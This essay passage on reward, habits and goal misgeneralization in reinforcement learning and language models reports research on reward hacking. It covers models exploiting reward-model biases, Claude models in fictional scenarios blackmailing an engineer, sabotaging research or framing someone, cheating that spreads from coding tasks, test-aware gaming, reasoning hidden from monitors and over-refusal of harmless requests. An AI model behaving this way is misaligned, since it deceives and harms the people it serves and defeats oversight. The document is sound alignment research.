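*Evidentialism about Reward* (de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes separating the reward signal from what the agent is trying to get. It starts from a puzzle about people and other animals. Whatever serves as their reward should be simple enough for inborn signals, such as the taste of sugar, to supply, and it should also be what they ultimately pursue. The taste of sugar meets the first requirement but is a poor fit for the second, because people also pursue science and love, and many can resist a button that would merely produce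 the signal.

People seem to acquire goals, such as proving a theorem, by learning. This is a problem for the alternative view that the reward is the achievement of whatever goals a person has acquired, because on that view a person needs a goal before they can learn.

de Font-Reaulx suggests that reward signals are evidence. The eye receives a pattern of light and the brain uses it to estimate how far away an object is, but the estimate is about the distance, not the light. In the same way, a reward signal would help the mind estimate a quantity called basic value, which is what it really tries to maximise.

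Suppose an agent thinks that a place is equally likely to be valuable or worthless. A valuable place gives a reward signal on 90% of visits and a worthless one on 10%. After one signal, the agent should be 90% sure that the place is valuable. If it then discovers that somebody has rigged the place to give the signal every time, the signal no longer counts as evidence, and the agent should go back to 50%. An ordinary reinforcement learner that received the signal on every visit would instead keep raising its estimate towards the full reward.

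Such an agent would have no reason to manufacture its own reward signals, because it would only mislead itself. It resembles the learner that Ho and colleagues built to treat praise as evidence of what its teacher wanted. It also has a similar weakness, because it needs a way to tell good evidence from bad. De Font-Reaulx accepts that if healthy eating has value but sugar triggers the signal, simple learning from the signal will not reveal what has value. The proposal also describes natural minds and does not fit the bicycle agent, whose update formula used every reward as given.

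If the proposal is right, the distinction between final and instrumental ends is less fundamental than it seems, because every motive tracks the same expected quantity and nothing has terminal or instrumental value "full stop". A misleading bonus could then give an agent a mistaken estimate of that quantity, but not a new final end. One could still test whether the agent's estimate for the green cell in the corridor fell once the cell no longer led anywhere.

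### When the coin moves

The moved-coin experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al.) separated the reward from other things that had always accompanied it. The agent, playing a game called CoinRun, kept running to the right-hand end of the level and still got some coins because they happened to lie in its path. A later paper, *CoinRun* (2023), repeated the experiment and found that the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, against 55.50% for a baseline agent. Even that small advantage may have come from being better at avoiding monsters and lava. The agent was barely drawn to the coin itself, even though every reward in its training had come from getting it.

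Langosco's team then examined the agent's actor, which chooses the moves, separately from its critic, which estimates future reward and helps to train the actor. Across 950 images from the game, the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, whether or not a coin was visible. So the researchers made the end wall passable. If the actor had been pursuing what the critic rated most highly, it would have stayed at the wall or come back to it. The agent reached the wall in 114 cases, and every time it ran through and kept going right.

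The coin earned the reward, the critic gave its highest ratings at the wall, and the actor ran right. On Schroeder's theory, the agent wants the coin it runs past, if the reward calculation counts as part of the agent. On a revised version of that theory, which identifies desires with what an agent expects to be rewarding, it wants to reach the wall. On the simplest action-based theory, it wants to run right. Only this last answer helps predict what the agent will do next, and a habit best explains why it runs right.

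When just 2% of the training levels had a coin in a random place, the agent missed far fewer coins. Shah and colleagues found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could later find coins anywhere. So an agent can learn to pursue the rewarded feature if training sometimes separates it from everything else.

The rewarded feature can be ambiguous. In another experiment from the same paper, an agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. Then, given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, leaving out those in which the line blocked its way. Training had rewarded colour and shape equally, so its preference for colour must have come from something other than the reward.

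### Keys that were only a means

Of these experiments, the one most relevant to shaping used no shaping reward. An agent moved through a maze with keys and chests. Opening a chest used up one key and earned a reward, while picking up a key earned nothing. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth having. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless.

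The agent made detours to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, which delayed its reward. With a discount factor of 0.99, a detour of 20 steps would reduce the value of the last chest by about 18%. A corner of the screen showed pictures of the keys the agent already had. Sometimes the agent got distracted by these pictures and spent the rest of the episode trying to reach them.

The agent thus pursued keys, which had been purely a means during training, even when they no longer led to anything. This can happen even if the designer uses no bonuses. A habit of heading for anything that looks like a key would have the same effect, so the keys had not necessarily become a final end. The attempts to reach the displayed keys fit such a habit well. One could test between the two explanations by blocking the usual route to a key and seeing whether the agent works out another.

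*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* also tests a measure of whether behaviour is goal-directed. The measure compares how probable an agent's path is if the agent is heading for some goal with how probable it is under an arbitrary rule for choosing moves. In a small grid world, it gave a probability of 0.9999 that a policy that went to the goal's old location was goal-directed. It gave 0.0674 for a policy that had memorised one route and moved at random when it started elsewhere.

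The measure distinguishes competent behaviour from a breakdown, but it does not show whether competent behaviour comes from a goal or a good habit. A policy that steps towards the same square from every position will look goal-directed even if it contains no representation of that square. The calculation also becomes impractical in large environments, so the researchers could not apply it to CoinRun.

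### Language models that know about their rewards

Unlike the bicycle agent, a language model can read about its own training, which gives it a way to represent the reward. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model on documents about biases in reward models, and then trained it to exploit some of those biases. The model also exploited biases that it had not been trained to exploit.

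Separate habits cannot explain the extra behaviours, because those behaviours had never been rewarded. A model that aims to get high scores from the reward model would behave this way, but so would one that had learned to play a character with that aim. These explanations differ if the character disappears in other settings. The experiment shows that training can produce something like reward-seeking in a model that has information about what is rewarded. It does not measure how often ordinary training does so, because the researchers supplied that information on purpose.

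### What carries over to new situations

Habits and broader aims should also differ in how far they carry over to new situations. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues studied this in Anthropic's Claude models (*Teaching Claude Why*, 2026). In fictional scenarios, the models sometimes blackmailed an engineer, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime. Training one model on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant refused similar temptations lowered the average rate of this behaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also reasoned about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%.

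A much smaller set of conversations, in which the model advised users about their own ethical dilemmas, worked as well as the best training on test-like cases and also improved the model's results on a broader assessment. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had been trained on cases that resembled the blackmail test and almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. Training on the right action alone seems to have produced something closer to a narrow habit, while training on the reasons had a broader effect.

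Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about Claude's intended character and stories about AIs that behave well. This reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a related experiment, the benefit of such documents lasted through later training with rewards. But that training rewarded harmless behaviour, so it did not test whether good character survives a reward that favours bad behaviour. The researchers say they do not expect these methods to stop a model from learning to hack rewards where its training encourages this.

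Seven months later, a summary from the same company was less encouraging. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two statements are compatible, because the May results came from the most successful of many attempts and from a limited set of tests. But together they make it unsafe to assume that a trait a model shows in training is an aim it will have everywhere. MacDiarmid and colleagues found the opposite problem, in which cheating on coding tasks spread to behaviour that nobody had rewarded.

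### Working backwards to the reward

Instead of waiting for a model to meet a new situation, one can try to infer what it is after from how training changed it. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR3*, start from a formula for a model that maximises its reward while paying a penalty for drifting from its starting point:

reward of an answer = β × log(probability after training / probability before training) + constant

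Here β is the strength of the penalty, and the constant depends on the question but not on the answer. If training makes one answer four times as likely and another half as likely, the inferred reward of the first is higher than that of the second by β × log 8, or about 2.1β.

The researchers trained a network to pick out the trained model's answer from a group that also contained four answers from the original model. They used the network's scores as the inferred reward instead of calculating these probabilities directly. To check the method, they applied it to models trained with five known reward models. The inferred and true rewards ranked answers similarly, with correlations between 0.81 and 0.89. New models trained on the inferred rewards also wrote answers that a judge found almost as good as those of the models they were meant to reproduce.

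Beigi and colleagues then broke the inferred reward into simpler features. For a model that wrote overly long answers, 22 features stood out, in four groups: elaboration, repetition, needless caveats and padded lists. This fits either a model that aims at length or one with four separate habits, and nobody blocked one kind of padding to find out which.

A deeper limitation is that the formula assigns a high reward to anything training made more common, for whatever reason. The wrong answers that grew longer under GRPO earned no extra reward, yet the method would probably infer a reward for length. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that many rewards can lead to the same policy. Their method is useful for finding and reducing unwanted behaviour, and in one test it cut refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%. But it describes what the model tends to do and does not show whether the model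 is aiming at it.

### The cases side by side

The table compares the eight cases. "Loop" includes any behaviour that collected a reward or its substitute instead of achieving the intended goal. "No test" means that none of the experiments described so far answers the question.

| Case | Was the loop the best policy under the reward? | Could the learner represent the reward? | Did the behaviour outlast the reward? | Best-supported reading |
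|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | Probably not | No, it had only a table of estimates | No test | Habit |
| Racing boat | Better than finishing, but perhaps not the best | No test | No test | Undecided |
| Praise from trainers | Yes, for many far-sighted robots | Yes, the robots predicted it | No test | Reward signal, for robots that planned ahead |
| Curiosity and the television | Depends on the size of the bonus | No, except in a separate network | No test for the television; skills in Super Mario decayed | Habit |
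| Clicks and tokens | No, some animals lost food | Yes, at least partly | Yes, for a while | Rewarded feature for some cues; instinct for rooting and pecking |
| Pleasure and pain | No test | Yes | No clean test | Rewarded feature, but disputed |
| Length and style in language models | Sometimes for length; not for long wrong answers under GRPO | No test | Yes, for goblins | Habit for goblins; undecided for flattery |
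| Rewards for reasoning steps | Better than solving the problem, but perhaps not the best | No test | No test | Undecided |

The bicycle agent and the robot frogs both went in circles, but they chose their actions differently. The frogs compared the praise they expected from different routes, and some of the far-sighted ones found a new route when Knox and Stone blocked the old one. The bicycle agent could only look up its next movement in a table. Circling is therefore poor evidence of what an agent is pursuing unless we also know how it chooses its actions.

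An agent that is good at pursuing reward should not settle for a loop if another policy would earn more. The bicycle agent circled near its starting point when riding straight would have earned more reward, and the Brelands' pigs played with coins while they went hungry. Both cases are evidence against the view that the learner was skilfully pursuing its reward. That evidence is weaker if the learner could not have done better, which may be true of the bicycle agent.

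When the loop does earn more than the intended behaviour, as it did for the boat, the agent might be pursuing the score, pursuing the targets or repeating a learned sequence of turns. One test would be to remove the targets from the lagoon and run the trained agent again. If the boat kept circling, habit would be the best explanation. If it headed for targets elsewhere, it was more likely to have been pursuing targets. A test for the score would leave the targets in place but award points for something else, and the agent would need some way to observe the change.

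Most of the empty cells concern what happens after the reward stops. Designers who notice a loop usually correct the reward and retrain, so they have little reason to study the old agent. Psychologists have taken rewards away from animals for decades, which is why the evidence for a rewarded feature is strongest in animals. In those experiments, a cue could still reward a new action after experimenters had spoiled the food. Animals also seem to use several systems at once. A rat can expect food, find the lever attractive and have habits, so the three readings need not exclude one another.

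People are in some ways the hardest case. They can think about pleasure and seek it, but nobody can remove all the pleasure from caring for a child to see whether the parent still cares. The argument between hedonists and their critics therefore depends on indirect evidence, such as people's plans to have children, so the table's interpretation of this case is tentative.

Among artificial learners, the argument for the reward signal is strongest for language models, since they train on many tasks and may know how developers score them. The evidence is mixed, since the goblins look like a habit and the model that exploited untrained biases looks more like a reward-seeker. Turner's definition suggests testing whether a model would rather get a high score without finishing the task or finish the task without getting the score. But a model that recognised the test might choose whatever it thought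 the testers wanted to see.

The model's written reasoning might reveal this, but reading it is becoming a less reliable method. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2, a recent Anthropic model, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Investigations of misbehaviour often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, so Anthropic's researchers increasingly examine its internal activity directly.
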